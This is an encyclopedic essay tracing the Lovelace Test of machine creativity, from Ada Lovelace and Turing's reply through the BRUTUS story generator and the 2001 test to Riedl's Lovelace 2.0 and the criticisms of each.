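# The Lovelace Test for Machine Creativity

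## From Ada Lovelace's remark to a story-writing program, 1843–2000

The Lovelace Test is a test of machine creativity. A machine passes by producing something, such as a story or a mathematical proof, through a process it can repeat but its designers cannot explain. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) to replace the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had by then spent years building a program that wrote short stories.

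The Lovelace Test is named after Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published an annotated translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Most of her last note, Note G, explains step by step how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in mathematical analysis. Before that, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote, in a passage that the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints. It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

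Here, a machine originates something when it produces something new that is its own doing and not its designers'. Lovelace denied that the engine could do this, but she did expect it to help people make discoveries of their own. In the longer extract on Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she adds that arranging the formulas of analysis to suit the machine would throw many subjects in the science "into new lights".

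### Turing's reply

The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace a century later. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the game that became the Turing Test and then considered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, the sixth of which was Lovelace's. Turing first argued that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves, but that this did not show they lacked the capacity. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any machine that works in discrete steps could think for itself, Babbage's engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed.

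Turing then answers two looser versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replies that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from seeds that teaching planted. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replies, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and attributes this mostly to his own hasty calculations about what to expect. He expects critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act in his mind and that the machine deserves no credit for them. He answers that finding anything surprising takes the same mental act, whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He thinks the objection rests on the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact also knows at once everything that follows from it.

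Turing's reply addresses the word "surprise" better than it addresses Lovelace's objection. He would have been surprised less often by the same machine if he had been more careful, so his surprise is evidence about him. He gives a stronger example a few pages later. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. But the people he challenged could see only the replies, while Turing knew how the program worked. The 2001 test puts its question to the program's designer, which was Turing's role here.

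When defining "machine", Turing wanted to allow for one whose constructors could not satisfactorily describe how it operates "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He gave such a machine no special credit for creativity. He eventually limited the definition to digital computers, because one that permitted every technique might also include a human being grown from a single skin cell.

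Turing's other answer to Lovelace concerns learning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggests that an idea put into a machine may be like a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows. He suggests that most human minds give back less than one idea for each they receive, but a few give back a whole theory, and he asks whether a machine could do that too. He estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to build a machine that could play his game if they wrote everything by hand. He preferred to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, trying successive versions and keeping those that learned well, like a faster kind of evolution. Much of what such a machine did would come from its education, so it would be harder to say that its programmers had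 ordered it.

### The Turing Test and the charge of trickery

Turing's game began as a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now know, the interrogator questions one person and one machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

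The prediction had failed by 2000. The best-known contest was the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversation programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questions were enough to expose every entrant of the preceding decade. The programs' builders wanted the minor prize for best program of the year and had no serious hope that their methods would lead to a machine that could pass the Turing Test. One program, PC Therapist, fooled half the judges in 1991, but the trial was too small to support any general conclusion.

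Bringsjord thought the contests had gone wrong because of their structure. *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (Bringsjord, 2001) describes them as a match between human programmers and human judges, with the computation "simply along for the ride". The programmers know that they are only trying to make the judges believe in a mind. Bringsjord adds that the structure of the Turing Test itself cultivates "tricksters".

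The contests support the first charge well but the second less well, because Turing's proposal is more demanding than they were. The interrogator knows that one of the two parties is a machine, and a program would have to get through many trials. The five minutes and the 70 percent come from his prediction, and an organiser can make both stricter. However long the questioning lasts, though, the score depends only on what the judge believes at the end, so a programmer has every reason to use a shortcut that produces that belief.

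### The short short story game

Bringsjord had already proposed a different contest, storytelling, in *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), written after IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that chess is easy in a logical sense, because a mindless procedure that traced every line of play to its end could never lose. The Turing Test was too hard for the machines of the day. Storytelling addressed what he saw as Lovelace's point, that creating something requires originating it.

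In the short short story game, a computer and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence. In Bringsjord's example, a man named Gregor wakes to find a tentacle where his right arm had been. Each writes a story of under 500 words, aiming for rich characters, unpredictability and interesting language. Bringsjord set the limit to give the machine a chance, because he thought nobody would know where to begin with a program for novels. If a human judge cannot tell which story came from the machine, the machine wins. The Turing Test uses the same scoring rule, so the game is open to the complaint about trickery that Bringsjord made against that test.

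He expected machines to lose it permanently. He argued that a compelling story needs an author who can feel what it is like to be the characters, and that no machine will ever have experiences. He based the forecast more on that philosophical premise than on anything he had learned from engineering.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci, a scientist at IBM, built the program BRUTUS with the game in mind. By 1998 Bringsjord had put seven years and about $750,000 into the wider project. The first working version, BRUTUS.1, could not play the game. It had facts about professors, students and dissertations but none about insect anatomy, so it could not have responded to the sentence about Gregor. It could, however, write short stories about betrayal in universities.

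### How BRUTUS makes a story

The two men chose betrayal because of Bringsjord's view that first-rate narrative needs one of the old themes, such as betrayal, self-deception, unrequited love or revenge, as well as plotlines and rounded characters. A program can use a theme only if its knowledge base, the store of facts and rules from which it reasons, represents that theme exactly, so they set out to define betrayal.

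Their book of 2000, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, arrives at a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2000), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, describes these as conditions on the actions, goals and beliefs of two agents. The book also gives the concept as program code, which the digital-media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, reprints. In plain words, one person betrays another if:

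- the betrayer has an evil goal and a plan for reaching it;
- the plan includes saying something and thwarting something;
- the thwarting would prevent the betrayed person from reaching a goal;
- the betrayer's lie is an expression of support for that same goal;
- the betrayed person believes the lie.

BRUTUS.1 itself used a simpler version of betrayal, a form with slots for the two people, their goals, a lie, a place and an evil action. The form did not require the victim to believe the lie.

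The program starts a story by filling those slots, searching its knowledge base for two characters who already fit. It then advances the plot by having characters act on their goals under rules of behaviour. De Sousa quotes a rule that if the chairman of a thesis committee has asked a member to sign a student's thesis and the request is pending, the member answers and signs. Professor Hart, the villain of the sample stories, plans to lie and to refuse to sign, and his plan succeeds when the student, Dave Striver, fails his defense.

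The program then determines how to tell the story, in two separate layers. A story grammar, a set of rules for expanding a whole into its parts, fixes what the reader learns and in what order. The simplified example in the book breaks a story into a setting, the characters' goals and plans, the betrayer's evil action and the state of the betrayed. Further rules expand these until each part calls for a particular kind of sentence, such as a description of the setting from the victim's point of view.

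The wording comes from "literary augmented grammars", which are ordinary sentence grammars with extra conditions on what may fill each place. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.5*, traces one that describes a setting. It calls for three features in parallel, each from a list of things that readers associate with the place. For a university, the favourable list includes clocktowers, brick, ivy and youth, and the unfavourable one includes tests and "intellectual snobbery". A second set of lists supplies adjectives, so ivy may be lush and green in a favourable description or tangled in an unfavourable one. The grammar also requires a verb of feeling or thinking, which presents the setting from a character's point of view. The result is a sentence in which Dave loves the university's studious youth, ivy-covered clocktowers and sturdy brick.

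Because the layers are separate, the prose could change without changing the plot. The same kind of slot in the story grammar produced both that plain sentence and the more polished opening of the book's showpiece, where Dave loves "its sun-splashed verdant greens and eager youth".

### "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns"

Bringsjord uses one sentence to show how much of this was human work. Research had found that bizarre material holds readers' attention, so he and Ferrucci gave BRUTUS a way to produce it. The grammar for a bizarre analogy is *NP VP like ANP*, which stands for a noun phrase, a verb phrase, the word "like", and a second noun phrase of a special kind.

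1. The first noun phrase is the thing to describe, "Hart's eyes".
2. The verb phrase supplies "were", and the pattern itself supplies "like".
3. The special noun phrase needs a noun that the knowledge base records as an analog of the first one. Suns count as an analog of eyes.
4. It also needs a modifier from a list named *bizzaro_modifiers*, which links strange adjectives with objects. "Bleeding" is on the list.

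The rule as Bringsjord prints it allows only one modifier, so it does not account for "big". For the rest of the image, people decided that suns resemble eyes, put "bleeding" on the list, and wrote the pattern that joins them, though a reader may take the result for sinister imagination. Bringsjord credits such sentences to Ferrucci's work and denies that they come from BRUTUS "thinking on its own".

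### Readers and critics

The largest test with readers took place in autumn 1999 on the Amazing Instant Novelist, a writing site on America Online. *Creativity Ex Machina*, a press release from Bringsjord's university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes the rules. Stories had to be about self-betrayal and no longer than 500 words. Human entrants had a month to write them, and BRUTUS competed under a pseudonym. There were two votes, one for the best story and one to identify the machine's. Wardrip-Fruin, drawing on *New York Times* reports, adds that the site's staff picked four human stories from entries by 390 people.

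Only 25 percent of 2,000 voters identified the machine's story among the five. Blind guessing would have produced about 400 correct votes, and the readers cast about 500. If the votes were independent, that gap is too large to be luck, so some readers had noticed something, but three in four mistook a human author's story for the machine's. The Harvard Crimson's *Creativity Bit by Bit* (1999) reports that the BRUTUS story came last in the vote on quality. Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007) recounts an informal trial by the London *Sunday Times* in which a BRUTUS story fooled a British book agent.

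These results measure the prose of individual stories. The contest entry opened with Dave Striver loving the university, "at least most of the time", so it was a close variant of the book's main example, and one well-made text cannot show what a program is able to generate. Wardrip-Fruin examined the program's range and found almost none. Someone had to write each character by hand, along with the character's plan, the events and even the character's own version of each action. On his reading, the celebrated definition of betrayal contributed nothing creative, since the program used it only to find a match among elements already written to fit. Bringsjord had told the *Times* that BRUTUS produced its story in seconds. Wardrip-Fruin answers that its makers had spent far longer preparing that particular story, and he likens the project to a "literary hoax" that probably fooled the makers themselves.

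The hoax charge seems too strong when judged by the makers' stated views. They wrote in the book that human literary creativity lies beyond computation and that they were trying to "craft the appearance of creativity". Bringsjord later described a "bag of tricks" for persuading readers that something deep was going on, in PRI's *Computer Artist* (2013), and told the Brown magazine that enthusiasts lose sight of "how little machines do and how much people do". He puts "author" in scare quotes when he applies it to BRUTUS and says that it "doesn't originate stories", which is also why it fails the 2001 test. Wardrip-Fruin's criticism of the publicity is better supported. The university's press release called BRUTUS a "Silicon Hemingway", and the book describes an artificial storyteller that might one day take a human writer's job.

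The book also contains an early form of the idea behind the test. Bringsjord and Ferrucci define "creative distance" as the perceived gap between a program's initial data and its output. If a person examining how the program works could easily get from one to the other, people will be less inclined to find the program creative. Wardrip-Fruin objects that BRUTUS has hardly any creative distance. He also wonders whether this measure would count every statistical method applied to a large body of data as creative, since no human could carry out the calculations.

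De Sousa had questioned the same point in 2000, before the test appeared in print. He admired the program, BRUTUS, but found its authors' arguments against creative machines unconvincing. One argument was that machines only carry out algorithms, and algorithms produce nothing new. He replied that by this standard, no standard mathematical proof could be creative either. He also questioned their decision to work only with logic. They had defended it partly by arguing that the success of a neural network, a system that learns patterns from examples, would be "impenetrable" and so would teach us nothing about how it was achieved. De Sousa compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. If brains work by processes too complex to follow in detail, creativity may come from such processes. He suggested that BRUTUS may not seem creative because its authors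 had explained so well how it works, and that doubts might be harder to maintain about a program with far more complexity and knowledge. He thought the key to creativity may be "just enough of the right kind of ignorance in the face of complexity".

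## The 2001 test, its worked cases and the first objections

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci published their test a year after de Sousa's review. It depends on this kind of ignorance, specifically the designer's. The abstract of *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* describes the test as a relation between an artificial agent A, its output o and the human H who designed A. Roughly, A passes when H cannot account for how A produced o.

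Bringsjord introduces the idea in an essay on computer games, published the same year, with an imaginary AI researcher named Jones. Jones builds a program to originate stories, and it produces one that is "stunningly belletristic". Bringsjord argues that if Jones cannot explain how the program produced the story, and has no reason to suspect a freak hardware fault, we should regard the program as genuinely creative, at least provisionally.

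### Two definitions

Bringsjord first turns this into a "rough-and-ready" definition. A passes if and only if:

1. A outputs o;
2. o results from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error (the repeatability condition);
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o (the explanation condition).

He then offers a better definition, which differs only in the explanation condition. H must now be unable to explain o "by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base, and core functions". The architecture is the program's overall organisation, including its search methods. The core functions are its basic operations, such as its rules for drawing inferences. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) still used this wording to define the test.

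The addition specifies what an explanation has to be about. It rules out describing the currents in the computer's circuits or pointing out that Jones had asked for a story, either of which might have counted under the rough wording. This makes the test a little easier to pass, because only explanations of the approved kind now count against A. Critics soon noticed that the addition doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be.

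Bringsjord calls this a "meta-test", because the examiner can fit it to any domain by choosing what o is. For conversation, o is a sentence or series of sentences, as in the Turing Test. For mathematics, it is a proof that settles a given conjecture.

### What the designer may know, and for how long

H knows A's architecture, the contents of its knowledge base and how its main functions work, and can "freeze" any of these and inspect them. H can also spend months, or "even a year or two", on the explanation. Bringsjord thinks anything beyond a couple of years is perhaps unreasonable. He admits none of this is exact, but says nobody should hold him to a higher standard than Turing, who did not fix the parameters of his own test.

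The explanation need not come from H. Bringsjord suggests it could come from a scientist who watched the designers at every step and understood what they did. An example from the philosopher Darren Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, shows why a substitute is useful, although he devised it for a different argument. A composer writes a program that outputs symphonies she composed earlier in her career, and dies without telling anyone how it works. Nobody alive can explain the output, but nobody would say that the computer originated the symphonies. The program fails the 2001 test because anyone who knew what the composer knew could explain the output.

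The substitute makes up for a designer who is dead, lazy or slow, but not for one who is ignorant, because it has only H's knowledge. Whether A passes therefore depends partly on how well its designers understood what they were building. It may also depend on when somebody asks. If H found the explanation in the third year, the definitions leave open whether A would lose its pass, though Bringsjord's word "provisionally" suggests that it would.

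### Three machines that fail

The journal article includes a case about a car factory, which the blogger tra38 quotes at length in *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015). A robot assembling the bumper of a Toyota Camry attaches the spare tyre to it because of either a low-level hardware fluke or a programmer's bug. By luck, a few designers see in this the first step towards a car that is half saloon and half sport utility vehicle. The article asks whether we would credit the robot with originating a new car, and answers, "Of course not."

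The case is a reply to Turing's remark that machines often surprised him. The article argues that computers do unintended things either because we are not clever or careful enough or because hardware occasionally misbehaves, and that the machine has not "taken it upon itself to originate something" in either situation.

Of the two possible causes, a hardware fluke fails the repeatability condition, but a bug satisfies it, because the robot would keep misplacing the tyre until somebody corrected the code. The robot with the bug fails the test only because its programmers could find the faulty line and point to it. If they could not find it in two years, the robot would pass, which can't be the intended result. tra38 reads the passage as adding a rule against bugs, but neither definition contains one.

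tra38 also asks who should get the credit for the new car, if not the robot that built it. The designers did not think of it and the programmers were making a mistake. The best candidates are probably the designers who saw a new vehicle in a spoiled bumper, but they deserve credit for noticing it. The object itself was an accident that nobody originated.

In the second case, mathematicians have tried for decades to find out whether a certain formula follows from a set of axioms. Someone encodes the problem and gives it to OTTER, a well-known theorem prover. OTTER uses resolution, a method that assumes the formula is false and combines statements to look for a contradiction. It finds one, so the formula follows from the axioms. The media praise the machine as "brilliant" and "creative".

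OTTER still fails. Bringsjord says that its designer can give "a perfect explanation" from the three ingredients in the revised definition. The knowledge base is the encoded problem, the architecture is OTTER's search algorithms, and the core functions are its rules of inference. He adds that he routinely gives explanations of this sort himself. As a real counterpart he names the Robbins Problem, which asks whether three equations from the 1930s are enough to define Boolean algebra, and he credits OTTER with settling it. (The program that found the proof in 1996 was actually EQP, a close relative of OTTER.)

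The difficulty of the problem does not affect this verdict, and neither does the fact that nobody knew the proof beforehand. Once o exists, H only has to explain how A produced it, without having foreseen o or being able to find it unaided.

BRUTUS also fails, with Bringsjord and Ferrucci in the role of H, because they can trace its stories back to what they programmed. Formally, OTTER fails in the same way, but its makers supplied rules of inference and had no idea what the proof would be, whereas Bringsjord and Ferrucci supplied BRUTUS's themes, its imagery and most of its phrasing. Someone could think that OTTER originated something and BRUTUS didn't, but the definition doesn't allow for that distinction.

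### No standard of quality

Jones's program wrote a superb story, and OTTER's imaginary proof settled a famous problem, but neither definition requires the output to be good, important or new. A would pass with a dull story or a page of gibberish, as long as the process was repeatable and H could not explain how A produced the output.

In some domains the choice of o supplies a standard. A proof, for example, has to be correct to count as a proof. Choosing stories supplies no such standard, because a story can be bad and still count. An examiner could require a good story, but somebody would then have to judge it, and a pass would again depend partly on a reader's impression, as it does in the short short story game.

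### The argument about game characters

Bringsjord wanted the test for a practical reason. His essay asks whether anyone can build interactive digital entertainment, such as a computer game, with the dramatic power of *Hamlet*. He thinks such drama needs characters who are persons, and he lists five marks of a person: language, autonomy or free will, creativity, consciousness, and robust abstract reasoning.

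A leading AI textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, was organised around "intelligent agents". An agent takes in information from its surroundings, decides what to do, does it, and repeats. The simplest one in Bringsjord's essay looks up a colour code in a table and speaks the colour's name. A more complex one uses logic to reason about stenches and breezes in a cave, so that it can reach the gold without falling into a pit or meeting a monster called the wumpus. Bringsjord's students had built robots that could win this game. He was willing to believe that such methods would produce virtual rats, parrots and chimps, but doubted they would ever produce a virtual person, because agents seem to do only what their designers made them do.

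He sets out what he calls "The Argument That Worries Me":

1. Dramatically compelling interactive entertainment requires virtual persons, and therefore autonomous characters.
2. Autonomous characters would pass the Lovelace Test.
3. They would also be intelligent agents in the textbook's sense.
4. Intelligent agents fail the Lovelace Test.
5. So dramatically compelling interactive entertainment is impossible.

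The conclusion follows from the premises, since an autonomous character would have to both pass and fail the test. Bringsjord suspects that premise 1 is false. He thinks the drama may need only characters who *seem* autonomous, and that designers should therefore look for clever ways to fool players into believing they are dealing with people. He complained about this kind of trickery in the Turing Test, but it does no harm in a game, because nobody is using the player's belief as evidence of a mind.

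Premise 4 looks at least as doubtful. Bringsjord supports it by pointing out that existing systems fail, but their failure is weak evidence about later ones. The premise is also very broad. People take in information from their surroundings, process it and act, so they too are intelligent agents under this loose description. If fitting the description guaranteed failure, people would have no better claim to originality than the wumpus hunter.

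### How much detail counts as an explanation

The philosopher Graham Oppy and the computer scientist David Dowe objected to the explanation condition on similar grounds. Their objections were in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* entry by summer 2003, two years after the Lovelace Test appeared, and have hardly changed since.

Oppy and Dowe pose a dilemma about how detailed H's explanation must be. If H has to explain the output in complete detail, nobody can do it for any long and complex program ("Why did the computer output 3.16 rather than 3.17?"). Every such program would satisfy the explanation condition, however dull it was. If a rough outline is enough, H can say that the computer took some input, processed it and gave an answer. But people do that too, so by that standard it would be hard to maintain that anyone is ever creative. They see no reason to expect a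 relevant difference between people and machines at any level of detail in between. If there is none, they conclude, the test is trivial.

The revised definition gives some protection against the second half of the dilemma. "It took input and processed it" mentions no particular architecture, knowledge base or function, and is nothing like Bringsjord's explanation of OTTER. Nobody can explain a novelist's book the way he explains OTTER's proof, but that may only be because we know so little about brains. If neuroscientists one day learned enough to give such an explanation, and the test were our standard for people as well as machines, novelists would no longer count as creative, even if they wrote exactly as they had before.

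The first half is weaker than it looks. H has up to two years and can freeze the program and inspect it, which is often enough to find out why it printed 3.16. Abramson makes the related point that programmers can readily get a machine's complete internal state, either by having the computer print it out or by working through the program by hand, but struggle to get a general picture of what the program is doing. He gives this as the reason debugging is hard.

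The OTTER case suggests that Bringsjord had an intermediate level of explanation in mind, in which H names the parts of the program and shows how they lead to o. But he also says that the designers of existing systems can imagine producing the output themselves "by merely manipulating symbols" as the program directs. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could do this for any program. If that counts as an explanation, no digital computer can pass, and the AI researcher Mark Riedl (2014) later called the test unbeatable. If it doesn't count, the definition needs to say what more H must provide, and Oppy and Dowe are right that the definition never does.

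### Randomness and ordinary conversation

Oppy and Dowe also worry that the test rules out "by fiat" the possibility that creativity works best with genuine randomness. The repeatability condition does not quite do this. It requires that A can repeat the process, and a program that consults a random device can do so even if the output is different each time. The device is also not a hardware fluke, because the designers included it on purpose.

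The explanation condition is more of a problem, because when a program uses randomness, the result again depends on how much H has to explain. Suppose a program generates thousands of random plots and keeps the one that scores best on some measure. H can fully explain the procedure but not why it produced that plot rather than another. If explaining the procedure is enough, the program fails however good the plot is. If H must also account for the random draw, the program passes, but so does a program that merely rolls dice.

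Oppy and Dowe also object to the criticism of Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and his colleagues call his answer to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, since surprising someone is a long way from originating anything. Oppy and Dowe reply that people originate something almost every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. Conversation, which the Turing Test already uses, is therefore a perfectly good place to look for origination.

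This reply works if origination means producing something new and fitting. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci also want the new thing to be the machine's own doing, and a fitting new sentence could still come straight from a grammar that a programmer wrote, as BRUTUS's sentences did. But they then need to explain what makes a sentence a person's own doing. Oppy and Dowe point out that biology and genetic inheritance constrain people much as a program constrains a computer. They think that, with a sufficiently complex program on a fast enough machine, it would not be easy to say whether the two constraints still differed in kind. Bringsjord and Ferrucci believed in such a difference, having argued in their book that human literary creativity lies beyond computation. The test gives no independent support for that belief, because its definition doesn't require anyone to explain how a person produced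 something.

### Turing's learning machines

Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, defends Turing differently. He argues that Turing's answer to Lovelace lies more in the later pages about machines that learn than in the remarks about surprise, where critics have looked for it.

In his 2011 paper, Abramson attributes to Turing an "epistemic-limitation condition", which holds that a computer can think only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has access to its program. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In 1951 he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside it. On Abramson's account, a machine that learns may still fail the condition, because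 some learning machines are predictable, and a machine whose makers only build in programs they already understand is certain to fail it.

Two more of the passages he quotes come very close to the 2001 test. In 1951 Turing imagined programming a machine and having it do something interesting that nobody had anticipated. "I should be inclined to say that the machine had originated something," he said, and he denied that the originality would lie entirely with the programmers. In a discussion the next year he said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop calling it thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". He added that we might therefore be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand, in which case making a thinking machine would mean making one that "does interesting things without our really understanding quite how it is done".

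If Abramson reads Turing correctly, Turing considered something like the explanation condition half a century before Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed it as an improvement on his test. Turing's version also requires *interesting* things, whereas theirs has no requirement of quality. However, he offered it only as a tempting definition, which is weaker than endorsing it.

Unpredictable behaviour is also easier to achieve than behaviour that H cannot explain. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Abramson cites this to show that there will always be computers whose behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who knows how they work. But H can often explain afterwards what nobody could have predicted. OTTER's designers could not say in advance whether it would find a proof, but they could explain the proof once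 they had it. So a machine may surprise its maker in the sense that Abramson finds in Turing and still fail the 2001 test.

In a note to the 2008 paper, Abramson replaces "designed", the word Bringsjord and his colleagues use for H's relation to the agent, with "created", because he thinks "designed" concedes part of the question at issue. A designer typically intends a thing to behave in a way he or she has already conceived, but a creator may not. Abramson's example is God's creation of free human beings in Genesis. The change matters most for a learning machine. Its makers design the program that learns, but they need not have any conception of what it will do after years of education. Its teachers may know a good deal about the lessons and very little about the program, whereas the definition assumes a single H who knows both.

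## Lovelace 2.0 and the experiments that followed, 2014–2026

In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had become the first computer program to pass the Turing Test. In five-minute online chats, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was a person. According to Communications of the ACM, Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who announced the result, treated anything above 30 percent as a pass, so nine judges would not have been enough. Turing had offered the 30 percent figure only as a prediction.

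Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was among the experts who disputed the claim. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015) prints part of a conversation with the program. Asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman replied that it couldn't choose right now and had forgotten to ask where the questioner was from. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs. People make allowances for a boy writing in a foreign language. Bringsjord had complained about the same kind of trick in the Loebner contests.

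The episode drew attention back to the 2001 test. Bringsjord told Vice that he was a huge fan of Turing but that the Turing Test was inadequate. He doubted that any machine would ever pass his own test, and Vice presents this as the point of the test. He also said that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. The 2001 test does not require engineers to know that much, and the claim does not fit his own example of OTTER, whose designers could not foresee its proof.

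### Is the 2001 test unbeatable?

Bringsjord considered it the point of his test that no machine could pass, but Mark Riedl, who worked on story-writing programs at Georgia Tech, considered this a defect. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) argues that anyone with the resources to build an agent A can also explain its output o, given enough time. This holds even if A learns, because one can deduce the data it needed to produce o.

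This was a fair description of the story generators of 2014. Most of them, like BRUTUS, worked from a story world that somebody had described in advance, so their makers could trace a story back to that material.

Riedl's argument is weaker as a general one. Bringsjord limited the designer to a year or two, whereas Riedl's "sufficient time" has no limit. Building a machine also doesn't guarantee understanding it, as Turing recognised. The step about learning is incomplete too, because a list of the stories a program learned from identifies only its raw material. An explanation also has to show how the program got from that material to a particular story. Riedl quotes only the rough version of the 2001 definition, and a list of data falls well short of what the revised version requires.

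Riedl put the point more cautiously in New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014), calling it "very unlikely" that a programmer couldn't work out how the program had created something. A Georgia Tech press release reports another of his complaints, that the 2001 test sets no clear or measurable parameters. This is close to Oppy and Dowe's objection about how detailed an explanation must be, and it holds even if some machine could pass.

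### How Lovelace 2.0 works

Riedl's replacement needs a machine, a human evaluator and a human referee. One challenge runs as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a type of artifact, *t*, such as a story, a poem or a picture.
2. The evaluator adds a set of constraints, *C*. A constraint can be any requirement that a person can express in ordinary language.
3. The referee, an expert on that type of artifact, vetoes the task if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
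4. A makes an artifact, o.
5. The evaluator decides whether o is a valid example of *t* and meets every constraint in *C*.

In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a love story about a boy and a girl. Aliens have to kidnap him, and she has to save the world with a talking cat as her helper. If the machine succeeds, the evaluator can set a harder task.

The evaluator knows from the start that the other party is a machine and asks it for a specific work, such as a story about a cat. Goostman's methods would therefore fail, because changing the subject does not produce the story.

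Lovelace 2.0 does not judge beauty, and the artifact need not be better than what an average unskilled person could make. Riedl told New Scientist that he did not want to confuse intelligence with skill, since the average person "can play Pictionary but can't produce a Picasso". This avoids the trouble the short short story game had with readers' taste, although somebody still has to decide whether the artifact meets a vague requirement, such as a sad ending.

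Riedl says that the constraints make the test "Google-proof", meaning that a machine cannot find a finished answer online. He also thinks they make it resistant to the Chinese Room argument, in which the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Unlimited constraints rule out a book of ready-made answers, but Searle aimed his argument at every program that works by manipulating symbols, however flexible. A program that met all of an evaluator's constraints would therefore still be open to it.

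### The score

To compare machines, Riedl has several evaluators each run a series of challenges. The first challenge has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the machine fails. He defines *n*ᵢ as the first challenge that the machine fails for evaluator *i*. With *m* evaluators, the score is the mean:

score = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ) / *m*

Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula always comes out one too high. If three evaluators see first failures at 4, 6 and 8 constraints, the formula gives (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6, although the machine passed only 3, 5 and 7 challenges, a mean of 5. The error doesn't change the ranking of machines, but a machine that fails every evaluator's first request scores 1 instead of 0. Riedl later told MIT Technology Review that the number of rounds passed produces the score, so he presumably meant the score in this example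 to be 5. In the New Scientist interview he also lets a judge stop once satisfied, and then there is no first failure to put into the formula.

Each constraint counts as one, however hard it is to meet. "The story contains a cat" counts the same as "the last sentence changes the reader's opinion of the narrator". Riedl leaves measuring difficulty to future work. He does suggest recording a judge's requests and giving the same ones to other machines, which would allow a fair comparison between those machines but would not make scores from different panels equivalent.

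A machine can pass a single Lovelace 2.0 challenge, but the procedure doesn't define what it means to pass the whole test. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that it was "ultimately futile" to fix a boundary for intelligence, and asked whether anyone would set one for humans. He nevertheless wrote in his paper that no existing story generator could pass Lovelace 2.0.

### Creativity or following instructions

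Lovelace 2.0 has no explanation condition, so a program's score doesn't depend on whether its designers understand how it works. The evaluator looks only at the artifact, which makes the test behavioural again, like Turing's. A descendant of BRUTUS with a very large stock of handwritten themes and phrases could do well, although Bringsjord denied that BRUTUS originated anything.

Riedl still presents the test as a challenge to the idea that machines can originate creative artifacts. He reasons that a sceptical evaluator will choose constraints they expect the machine to fail to meet, and should then be somewhat surprised if it succeeds. This argument repeats Turing's answer to Lovelace and has the same weakness, because the surprise is evidence about the evaluator.

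Riedl has a stronger case for the test as a measure of intelligence. To write fiction to order, he argues, a program needs common sense, planning, some grasp of what other people think and feel, and a command of language. Because the evaluator may ask for anything, preparing the program for one narrow subject is not enough.

The case for creativity is harder to make, because the evaluator supplies so much of the invention. Riedl, not the machine, thought of combining a love story, an alien abduction and a talking cat. Each further constraint leaves the machine less to decide. A painter whose patron specifies the subject still has plenty to invent, but Lovelace 2.0 gives no credit for that kind of invention, so a dull story that meets six constraints scores the same as a brilliant one.

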